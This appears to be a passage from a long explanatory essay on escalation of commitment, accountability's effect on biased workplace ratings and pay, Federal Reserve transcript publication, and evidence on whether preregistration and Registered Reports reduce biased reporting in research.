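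The extra trust was partly justified. When the researchers asked people in the stranger's position how much they would return, those who had persisted offered 35% and the others 31%. The difference is real but small, and it doesn't show that persisting makes people more trustworthy. Earlier work by one of the researchers, Umphres (2020), suggests that observers value follow-through and not just a willingness to spend. Observers rated people who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent and warm, but the pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

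This is a good reply to the claim that escalation is always irrational, but it is less reassuring for an employer. The executive who finishes the inferior product may be acting rationally, since she keeps her reputation, but the company's shareholders lose money.

Trying to eliminate escalation could also lead managers to abandon promising projects too early. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in experiments with innovation managers, distinguish this mistake from persisting with a failing project. It is harder to notice, since nobody sees the profits a cancelled product would have made. A firm that investigates every expensive failure but never reviews its cancellations may teach its managers to give up too soon.

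### Two ways to announce a product launch

Suppose a manager tells her staff and several retailers in January, "We will launch this product in September." In June, 100 customers try it, and only 48 buy it again. She must now either launch a product that people don't much like or break her word. Her desire to be consistent and her desire to look reliable both push her towards the launch.

She could instead have said, "We will launch in September if at least 60 of the 100 trial customers buy it again." This is a conditional commitment, because she states in advance what result would change the plan. With 48 repeat customers, she would keep her word by cancelling, and the people who heard her in January could point out the inconsistency if she launched anyway.

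The most direct evidence for the second announcement is Simonson and Staw's finding that minimum targets reduced commitment to a losing course of action. This supports setting a threshold before the results arrive. But the finding comes from one laboratory study, and another part of that study has failed to replicate. It also does not show that announcing the threshold publicly adds any benefit. None of the experiments described here compared a conditional announcement with an unconditional one.

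The rest is inference. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to what they had written, so it is reasonable to expect people to stick to a written rule too. Observers trust people who follow through, so they might also trust a manager who follows her own rule by cancelling. Both inferences are plausible, but whether a rule's condition has been met is more open to argument than the length of a line, and a manager who has spent six months on the product will have a strong motive to argue that it hasn't been met.

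Scheduled reviews often don't seem to be enough to make people drop a failing plan. Schmidt's *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* describes how companies review new products at several stages so they can drop weak ones, but often continue despite ominous forecasts and then fail in the market at much greater cost. A review with no agreed pass mark lets a manager decide what counts as good enough after seeing the numbers. A precise threshold removes some of that freedom, but she could still extend the trial, count customers who took a free sample, or announce that the target had always been too strict. Scientists who register research plans face a similar temptation to change them. Naming in January who will count the customers, and on what date, would probably help.

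A strict rule can also lead to the wrong decision, especially when the trial is small. Suppose a product passes if at least 60 of 100 customers would buy it again. A product that half of all customers would buy again has about a 3% chance of passing, and one that 70% would buy again has about a 1% chance of failing. With 20 customers and a threshold of 12, those chances rise to about 25% and 11%. If a manager publicly promised to follow the result of such a small trial, the decision would depend heavily on luck.

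Other people may need more certainty than a conditional promise gives them. A retailer who has to clear shelf space by August can't easily plan around "if the trial goes well", and may give the space to a competitor. The manager could promise the retailer unconditionally that she will announce the decision by 1 July, and make only the launch depend on the trial. The analyst, who has already promised her report for June, could likewise say in March which results would lead her to recommend ending the programme.

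## Do the effects found in the laboratory appear in real jobs?

Some of the effects appear in real jobs, but less reliably than the laboratory experiments suggest. In a very large workplace experiment, making managers accountable didn't detectably narrow the racial gaps in their ratings. Pay gaps shrank at a firm that built accountability into how it set pay, though something else may have caused this. There is little other evidence from real workplaces. For example, all nine experiments pooled in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* took place in laboratories.

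### A message to 3,266 managers

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) reports an experiment at one company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. In preregistered analyses, the researchers found no evidence that an accountability message narrowed the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees. Similar wording did change people's decisions in an accompanying online experiment.

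The researchers think it unlikely that they had too few managers to detect an effect or that the managers weren't paying attention. The sample was large. Assuming that half of the managers received the message and 30% of the employees belonged to minorities, the researchers could estimate a change in the gap to within roughly 0.07 standard deviations. Whether that is precise enough depends on the size of the original gap. If it was only 0.1 standard deviations, the message could have halved it without the researchers being able to detect the change.

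Another possibility is that managers already have firm opinions of the people they rate. Someone in an online experiment reads a few lines about a stranger, whereas a manager has worked with the employee for months and may remember last year's rating. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational company where managers normally saw employees' ratings of themselves. When managers could no longer see these self-ratings, their own ratings matched them less closely, but the race and gender gaps stayed the same because managers anchored on previous years' ratings. A manager who carefully adjusts last year's rating will still keep most of any bias in it. If this explains the result, the message should have worked better for new employees, who had no earlier ratings.

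The managers were probably also accountable before they read the message. Unlike an anonymous participant in a laboratory, a manager already has to expect her boss and the employee she rated to question a rating, so the message may have added only a little accountability. It may also have conflicted with the scrutiny managers cared about most, that of their employees, since earlier research has found that people tend to inflate ratings when they must answer to those they rate.

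The gap may have come from minority employees receiving worse assignments or less training, rather than from that year's judgements. If so, a manager who judged their work fairly would still have given them lower ratings on average, so the managers may have taken the message seriously but had no bias to correct in their ratings.

Laboratory results are also mixed. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes experiments in which students who expected to justify their decisions favoured their own group less when handing out rewards, and were less biased against a Hispanic student accused of assault. But in the two studies in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability had almost no effect on how much participants favoured attractive people (d = 0.03, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.16, and d = 0.004, −0.14 to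 0.15). Having participants form a specific plan for avoiding the bias did reduce it in the same studies, by about d = 0.2. The workplace result may have surprised people partly because the successful experiments are better known.

### A procedure that stayed in place

Emilio Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) is more encouraging. It covers pay decisions about almost 9,000 employees of a large private company. At first, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same performance rating, job, work unit and manager. The shortfall was roughly half a percent of salary a year, or about $200 for someone earning $40,000. The gap narrowed after the company introduced accountability and transparency into its pay decisions in 2004.

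The company did much more than send a message telling managers that someone might question their decisions. Each year, senior managers had to fill in a form justifying every employee's raise. A committee checked that raises reflected performance and gave executives yearly reports comparing pay across work units. Managers may be able to ignore a message without hearing about it again, but they would find it harder to skip the form because its absence is easy to notice.

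The committee also had a clear standard, that two people with the same job and rating should get similar raises. There is no such standard for deciding whether work deserves a 4 or a 5. The company's ratings didn't differ significantly by race or gender, and the pay gap arose when managers turned those ratings into raises. The 2026 experiment tried to change the ratings themselves, so both results could be right. Accountability may help managers apply a rule consistently but do little to improve judgements that no rule covers.

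However, a before-and-after study can't show that the new procedures caused the improvement. The company didn't randomly choose which managers would be accountable, although a University of Michigan seminar series' summary of an early version called the study a field experiment (ICOS, 2011). Anything else that changed around 2004 could have contributed. For example, Castilla had just shown the chief executive and other leaders that their company had a pay gap, and managers may have become more careful once they knew that their bosses were worried about it. Introducing the procedures in some randomly chosen divisions a few years before the others would have dealt with most of these problems, but it wouldn't have separated the effect of accountability from that of transparency, because the company introduced both together.

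Castilla checked whether staff turnover explained the result and concluded that it didn't, but one of the checks supports this less than it appears to. Among employees whose managers were there throughout, the estimated shortfall for Black employees was about 0.5% before the change and 0.6% after it. It stopped being statistically significant only because the later estimate was far less precise. A direct comparison of the two periods across the whole company did find a significant change, so the gap probably narrowed, but it may not have closed.

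A randomised experiment suggests that a procedure can narrow pay gaps without making anyone more accountable. Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka (2023), in *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases*, worked with a technology firm where 623 managers set raises for 8,951 employees. Each manager normally received a budget worth the same percentage of every employee's salary. For randomly chosen managers, the researchers replaced this with a formula:

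money budgeted for an employee = k × (1 − p²)

Here k is an amount fixed for the job and country, and p is the employee's position in the salary range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If k is 2,000 euros, an employee a fifth of the way up the range adds 1,920 euros to her manager's total, and one four-fifths of the way up adds 720. Managers could still divide the total as they liked.

Under the old system, women's raises were about 12% smaller than those of comparable men. The formula narrowed this gap, and the gap disappeared when managers also saw the percentage budgeted for each employee and were asked to use it as a guide. The researchers found no sign that managers stopped rewarding good performance. Some managers disliked the change, particularly those who received the new budget without guidance for individual employees.

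The formula does not use gender, and nobody had to defend a decision. Most of the effect seems to have come from moving money towards managers whose staff were paid relatively little. Some of the improvement at Castilla's company might likewise have come from clearer rules, and might have happened even if nobody had read the forms.

### Who is checking, and what do they want?

An employer that wants managers to justify their decisions must also choose who will hear the justifications. Williams (2018), in *Accountability as a Debiasing Strategy*, tested whether the race of these people matters. In an online experiment, 182 white Americans imagined serving on a company committee that was reviewing John's promotion over Darnell. The two had similar evaluations, but John was promoted after he became friendly with a senior partner and received better assignments. Half of the participants saw names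 suggesting that the three other committee members were white, and the rest saw names suggesting one white, one Black and one Asian member.

Of the participants who expected to share their recommendation with the diverse committee, 37% chose Darnell, compared with 24% of those assigned to the all-white committee. This is a large difference for a change of two names, but the evidence for it is weak, because the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 26 percentage points and the result is significant only in a one-tailed test. Participants' gender seemed to matter more, since 39% of women and 11% of men chose Darnell.

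Participants may have been conforming to what they thought the committee wanted, as people did with known audiences in Tetlock's experiments. They might have guessed, for example, that a committee member named Darius Washington would sympathise with Darnell. But participants assigned to the diverse committee also rated workplace diversity as more important (75 against 68 out of 100) in answers they knew the committee wouldn't see. They were also more likely to mention favouritism or bias when explaining why John had been promoted. So the names may have affected what participants noticed as well as what they were willing to say.

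Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that accountability reduces racial bias. Every participant was accountable to a committee, so Williams compared two audiences, not accountability with anonymity. Darnell was also always the man passed over. A version in which John was passed over in the same way would show whether participants treated the two men differently because of race or just objected to favouritism.

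What the questioner plans to check may matter as much as who she is. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (2015), Self, Mitchell and colleagues had nearly 300 business students screen 75 fictional applicants for a management job. Each application showed a photograph, the applicant's years of experience, and scores for technical skill and teamwork. The students sorted the applicants into seven groups, from "definitely interview" to "definitely not interview".

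Some students were anonymous. The others expected to explain their decisions to an experimenter who suspected that discrimination was still a serious problem. Under identity-blind accountability, she would check that the student had judged every applicant consistently and fairly. Under identity-conscious accountability, she would compare the share of women and minorities among those chosen for interview with their 60% share of the applicants, and look especially closely if it fell short.

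Students who expected a check on fairness treated equally qualified applicants about the same, whatever their race or sex. Those who expected a check on numbers favoured women and Black applicants over equally qualified white men. They also chose very slightly weaker candidates. In the second-highest group, the average skill score was 4.92, compared with 4.97 under the fairness check. Students who expected the numbers check also felt a little less trusted than the anonymous students did.

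The students had little bias to begin with. On the whole they slightly preferred women, and Self and colleagues report no general prejudice against Black applicants. The experiment therefore can't show that one form of accountability removed a bias and the other reversed it. It shows quite clearly that people respond to what they expect someone to count, but it gives little evidence on whether a fairness check would work on a manager who does discriminate, or whether a numbers check would make her overcorrect.

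### Judges and regulators with a realistic case

Professionals don't always respond to a message about accountability, even in a classroom. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes three experiments based on Tetlock's murder case, with 86 students, 77 regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. In their version, a public-service organisation had gone bankrupt, and its chief executive might have mismanaged it. Participants read nine pieces of evidence against him and nine in his favour, without taking notes or turning back, and then estimated how likely he was to be guilty.

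In the first two experiments, some participants read that others would assess their judgement. This made no difference to the results, but many participants seem to have missed or ignored it. The order of the evidence swayed the regulators as much as it did the students, and those who read the incriminating facts last judged the executive more harshly.

The third experiment used a simpler, stronger warning. Accountable participants now expected to explain themselves face to face to the colleagues and professors in their workshop. The reported benefits for decision time, recall and recency bias come from this experiment, in which accountable participants also made fewer factual mistakes about the case. But they were no more likely to weigh the evidence on each side against the other, and many just listed points. Accountability seems to have made them more attentive without making their reasoning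 more sophisticated, which is a smaller benefit than Tetlock's work had suggested.

People probably respond to a questioner they are about to meet but overlook a sentence in the instructions. The third experiment also used different people, though, so the stronger warning may not fully explain the result. The benefits may also be smaller in real cases, because a regulator who can reopen the file doesn't depend on her memory as these participants did.

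If it is right, it partly explains the 2026 result. The managers in that experiment probably read the message, but reading about accountability is different from knowing who will ask you about a particular rating and when.

### After the scrutiny ends

Research by Brittany Solomon, Cindy Muir and Matthew Hall in the *Academy of Management Journal* suggests that a few months of scrutiny would not teach managers to be fair once it ends, according to Lab Manager's *Workplace Bias Suppression Can Be Difficult to Sustain, Study Shows*. The researchers studied the chief executives of large American companies, Supreme Court justices who revisited an issue in a later case, managers recalling their own decisions, and people responding to hypothetical scenarios.

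People who had suppressed a bias while they were highly accountable tended to reverse their decision once they were less accountable. A manager who avoids favouring a friend while others are watching may favour him once they stop. Such people kept thinking about how things would have gone had they chosen differently, and regretted not following their own preference. Adding scrutiny later didn't help much either, since people who had already indulged a bias tended to stick with it, apparently because they were proud of the decision and thought it was right.

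The second pattern is much like the defensive bolstering in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, and is another reason to warn people before they decide.

In some of the data, the first pattern could appear simply because people usually return to their typical decisions after an unusual one. Suppose a conservative justice votes the conservative way 80% of the time, depending on the details of the case. After she votes the liberal way once, there is still an 80% chance that her next vote will be conservative, even if she feels no regret and scrutiny hasn't changed. Experiments with hypothetical scenarios can avoid this problem by randomly assigning when people are accountable, but they again leave doubt about whether people behave the same way at work.

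If the researchers are right, firms have a reason to keep using procedures like those at the company Castilla studied. A firm that dropped its forms and its committee after a few good years might see the pay gap return. But keeping the procedures is expensive, and a firm whose gap has closed will be tempted to conclude it no longer needs them.

### Publishing the Federal Reserve's discussions

The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee, which meets in private. Until 1993, most of the committee's members believed that staff erased the recordings of their discussions after writing the minutes. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve decided to publish them after a delay of about five years. From then on, members knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

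Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about before and after this change. A simple before-and-after comparison would have the same weakness as Castilla's, because the economy and the committee's work were also changing. So they compared newer members with more experienced ones, on the theory that people who have yet to establish a reputation have more reason to care how they look:

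effect = change among newer members − change among experienced members

An event that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, would cancel out. The method still works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and it misses any effect of publication that both groups shared.

Newer members seem to have prepared better once they knew about the transcripts. They covered more topics when discussing the economy and cited more figures. But they became less willing to join in debate. To weigh these effects, the researchers measured how much each member's remarks shaped what others discussed next. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that their better preparation outweighed their reluctance to debate. But influence is only a rough guide to quality, since even a well-prepared remark can lead a committee in the wrong direction.

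Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to speak against the chairman's proposed interest rate after 1993. The committee already published its formal votes, so the change was in what members were willing to say aloud. Some of the decline may have happened because the chairman, Alan Greenspan, became more widely admired during the 1990s and because the strong economy gave members less reason to disagree with him. But the newer members' reluctance to debate also suggests that publicity discouraged disagreement, and it is harder to attribute to Greenspan's reputation, which their experienced colleagues knew about too.

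These experts, whose decisions affect millions of people, prepared more carefully under scrutiny and took fewer risks in front of an audience, as the laboratory findings would suggest. A committee might preserve more of the benefit by publishing the analysis members bring to a meeting and keeping their discussion private. Neither study could test this, because the Federal Reserve released the analysis and the discussion together.

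## Does registering a research plan in advance reduce biased reporting?

Registering a research plan probably reduces biased reporting when the plan is detailed and someone checks that the researchers followed it. Registration alone seems to do much less. Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so, and some leading journals have shown little interest in correcting this.

Preregistration means depositing a dated research plan before collecting or analysing the data. It is a useful test of public commitment because anyone can compare a scientist's public plan with the published paper, even years later. A manager's promise to launch a product only if the trial goes well is harder to check, because she can later claim that she meant something slightly different. Scientists also have a motive to depart from their plans, since journals are more likely to publish a study that found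 the effect the researchers were looking for.

### Twenty chances to succeed

Suppose a researcher tests a sleep programme that does nothing at all. She measures 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure, mood and memory, and treats a result as significant if it falls below the usual 5% threshold. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them appears to show an effect is

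1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So she has a 64% chance of finding a publishable result even though the programme has no effect. With five outcomes the chance would be 23%, and with one outcome chosen in advance it would be 5%. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers the chance somewhat. But she can also choose which participants to exclude and which statistical model to use, and each choice raises the chance again.

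If memory is the only outcome that improved, she may sincerely come to think that memory was always the best measure of sleep, much as Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning would predict. Readers who see only the memory result can't know about the other 19 outcomes.

How much a registration restricts a researcher depends on its type. A bare registration records that the study exists and roughly what it will measure. This makes it harder to hide the study or replace its main outcome. But if she measures 20 outcomes and registers only "health outcomes", she can still choose almost any of them as the main one. She can also analyse the data however she likes.

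A detailed analysis plan removes most of these choices, provided she follows it. It might specify one memory test, taken after 12 weeks, who will be excluded, and which model she will use. But the plan doesn't oblige any journal to publish a disappointing result, so she might still leave the study unpublished.

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the study before the researcher collects any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals now offer this format. Once the journal accepts the study, it guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the agreed methods. She can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. This is close to process accountability, since the journal judges her methods rather than her results.

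### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial is meant to measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

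In 12 of the 25 later trials, treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have reported a benefit in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, close to the 57% before 2000.

The decline is suggestive, but a lot else changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had got better, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. The institute also became much more involved in designing the trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

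The change in the outcomes measured doesn't explain the decline. Many early trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 afterwards.

The timing of registration is a more serious problem. The public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so many of them must have been registered after they had begun. Their researchers may well have already fixed the main outcome in a private protocol, in which case a public commitment can't fully explain their restraint.

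### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economics allows a more direct comparison between registering a study alone and registering it with a detailed analysis plan, because the American Economic Association's registry makes the plan optional. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 papers reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals. The researchers counted 83 of the papers as preregistered, 44 of them with a detailed plan.

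If researchers adjust their analyses to make disappointing results significant, there should be too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. Among results close to the 5% threshold, about the same share were significant in preregistered papers as in other papers. But among preregistered papers, that share was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a detailed plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much journals favoured significant results. A significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when researchers had registered without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely when they had registered with one.

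Papers with a plan did not have significantly fewer barely significant results than papers with no registration, as they should if plans prevent p-hacking. This weakens the obvious reading that the plan matters and the registration doesn't. The 39 papers with a registration but no plan may instead have been unusually bad, perhaps because some authors registered only to satisfy a journal. The researchers adjusted for the journal and some author characteristics, but they couldn't measure how scrupulous anyone was. They also found no difference at the 10% threshold, and they call the analysis of plans exploratory because it wasn't in their own plan.

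Their definition of preregistration was also generous. A study counted if its researchers registered it before the trial ended. Only 29 of the papers would have qualified if researchers had been required to register by the start of the trial.

In psychology, preregistration usually includes an analysis plan, so the economics result suggests it should help there. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. They found no detectable difference in effect sizes or in the share of significant results, which was about two-thirds in both groups. The preregistered studies had much larger samples, averaging 960 people against 537. Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size didn't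 change the findings.

Parapsychology shows a more striking contrast. If telepathy and the like don't exist, as most scientists think, an honest test of them should give a significant result only about 5% of the time. *Study preregistration* (2026) examined a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh. Of 100 preregistered hypotheses, 16% had significant results, compared with 46.6% of 204 hypotheses in papers without preregistration. Preregistration seems to go with a much lower rate of dubious findings, though 16% is still too high if there was nothing to find. Some of the hypotheses may have concerned ordinary psychology, where real effects are more likely. Also, only 38 of the 53 registered studies meant to test a hypothesis had posted their results, and the other 15 may have turned out differently.

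### When the journal decides first

The largest difference appears when publication no longer depends on the result, as with Registered Reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results at least partly supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

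Good predictions can't explain a 96% success rate. Researchers often aim for a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, such studies would succeed only about 80% of the time. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about similar figures in sports science. Many psychology studies have smaller samples, so their success rate should be lower still. Either researchers are adjusting their analyses and hypotheses to fit the data, or many unsuccessful studies are never published.

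Differences in who chooses Registered Reports and what they test could explain part of the 52-point gap between 96% and 44%, but probably not all of it. A researcher with guaranteed publication is freer to test a riskier idea, and one who doubts a famous finding may choose this format to repeat the experiment. Both would lead to more negative results even if reporting were no more honest. Researchers who choose Registered Reports may also have been more careful to begin with.

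### What happened when someone checked

These comparisons don't show whether researchers did what they had registered. To find out, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which researchers should report every outcome they planned and explain any changes. The team compared each of the 67 papers with the trial's protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was public.

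The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. In 58 of the 67 trials, the team found departures from the plan that the paper should have declared, and sent the journal a short letter listing them.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
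|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 0 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the ones it accepted, and the *British Medical Journal* published its two only as online comments, though it formally corrected one of the trials. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that they wouldn't ordinarily consider letters that only noted a difference from the registry. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had no space to report every planned outcome, but its papers added new ones. It also said interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial, so very few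 readers are likely to do it.

These figures overstate how many trials were seriously misleading. The team counted the same measurement at a different time as a different outcome, so a paper could fail because it reported a blood test at four weeks instead of eight. They deliberately did not judge whether a change mattered or why it was made. A 2015 review they cite provides some evidence on motives. In eight earlier studies that examined this, switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

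The project still shows that making a plan public isn't enough to ensure that researchers follow it. The researchers knew that anyone could look up what they had registered, but most of them departed from it without telling readers. Nobody in particular has the job of comparing a trial with its registry entry, whereas in the savings and health studies a specific person usually received the progress reports.

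### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits suggest that the problem has continued, although it varies widely between fields. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 papers from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the preregistered papers and 57% of the others, a small difference in the expected direction. But of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had either registered no hypothesis or registered a different one, which may help explain why the difference was small.

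Medical researchers seem to stick more closely to their primary outcomes than to the rest of their plans. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) found that the registry and the paper differed on primary outcomes in 8 of 45 trials and on secondary outcomes in 30. The comparison used the last version of each registry entry, so it missed any changes that researchers had already made to the registered outcomes during the trial. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) found that the results posted in the registry were consistent with those in the paper in 67% of trials. Only 7 trials (2.7%) had a registered primary outcome that was no longer primary in the paper.

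Reviews of existing research did better. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026) found that 29 of 129 reviews of this type of light therapy departed from their registered protocols. Most changes were minor, such as searching an extra database, and only 6 reviews made changes likely to affect how readers understood the findings. Each audit counted different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

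Audits can also overrate vague plans, because a vague plan is hard to violate. Brodeur and colleagues found that 74% of the results in papers with vague registrations concerned a registered outcome, compared with 68% in papers with specific ones. A researcher who registered "business practices" can report any result about the business and still match her plan. Vague plans are common in psychology too. Hahn, Glöckner and colleagues (2025) checked preregistrations for six basic elements, including the measures and the planned analyses, and found that only about half contained all six.

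### Do fixed plans discourage discovery?

Some researchers and editors object that strict plans make science worse. Trials run into unforeseen problems, such as large numbers of participants dropping out. A researcher may learn halfway through that her main measure doesn't work, or notice something more interesting than what she was looking for. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* told Goldacre's team that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Detailed plans also take time to write, which is harder to find for a junior researcher without assistants.

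The usual reply is that a plan forbids only undisclosed changes. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so and give a reason, and COMPare counted declared changes as correct reporting. Registered Reports allow researchers to add unplanned analyses. According to FORRT's guidance on replications, departing from a plan is not wrong in principle, as long as researchers list every change and show how it affected the results.

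Bennett and colleagues, for example, changed the plan for their own study without depriving readers of any information. They had planned to compare four tiers of journals, but they merged the bottom two because the lowest tier had published too few papers. They reported the change in the paper and published the original analysis in a supplement.

This reply seems right to me in principle, but it depends on researchers actually disclosing their changes.

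Researchers in the COMPare trials declared only 14% of the outcomes they added. Disclosing a change also doesn't make the result as reliable as a planned one. If a researcher looks at 20 outcomes and openly reports that she switched to the one that worked, readers know to be sceptical, but they can't tell from her p-value how sceptical to be. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) proposes a statistical correction that treats a departure from the plan as a result the researcher might not have reported if the data had come out differently.

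There is little sign so far that Registered Reports are duller than other papers. In an experiment by Soderberg and colleagues, 353 scientists rated a sample of both kinds. They judged the Registered Reports more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. This is only weak evidence about whether registration hinders discovery, because the scientists rated finished papers and couldn't see ideas that researchers had dropped for not fitting a plan.

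### Three ways a plan could work

A registered plan could reduce bias by leaving researchers with fewer choices, by making them afraid of being caught, or by securing publication regardless of the results. The existing studies only partly separate these causes.

The economics papers provide the most direct evidence about researchers' choices. All 83 studies were publicly registered, but those with a detailed plan had fewer barely significant results. A detailed plan makes departures from it easier to spot, so fear of detection could explain some of the difference.

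COMPare found too many unannounced changes for fear of detection to be very strong in general, but it may still discourage changes where they are easiest to check for. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had public protocols for 19 of its 22 trials, and its papers correctly reported 96% of their primary outcomes. The two journals without any public protocols had the worst figures, but they published only eight of the trials, and the registry entries COMPare used instead may have been less accurate than protocols. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s papers also correctly reported only 47% of their secondary outcomes, so publishing the protocol didn't make researchers careful about everything.

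Guaranteed publication removes much of the reason to cheat. This may be why Registered Reports in psychology have many more negative results than ordinary papers, while preregistration alone made no detectable difference in the matched comparison. But Registered Reports also differ in that reviewers improve the plan beforehand and check afterwards that the researcher followed it.

Some journals offer a variant that could help to separate these causes. Reviewers decide whether to accept a finished study without seeing its results. This stops them from favouring positive findings, but the researchers have already seen their data and could have chosen an analysis to suit it. If these papers reported negative results as often as Registered Reports do, the publication decision would probably matter more than the fixed plan. A stronger test would require all researchers to write equally detailed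 plans, then randomly assign who is guaranteed publication and who expects an auditor to compare the plan with the paper.
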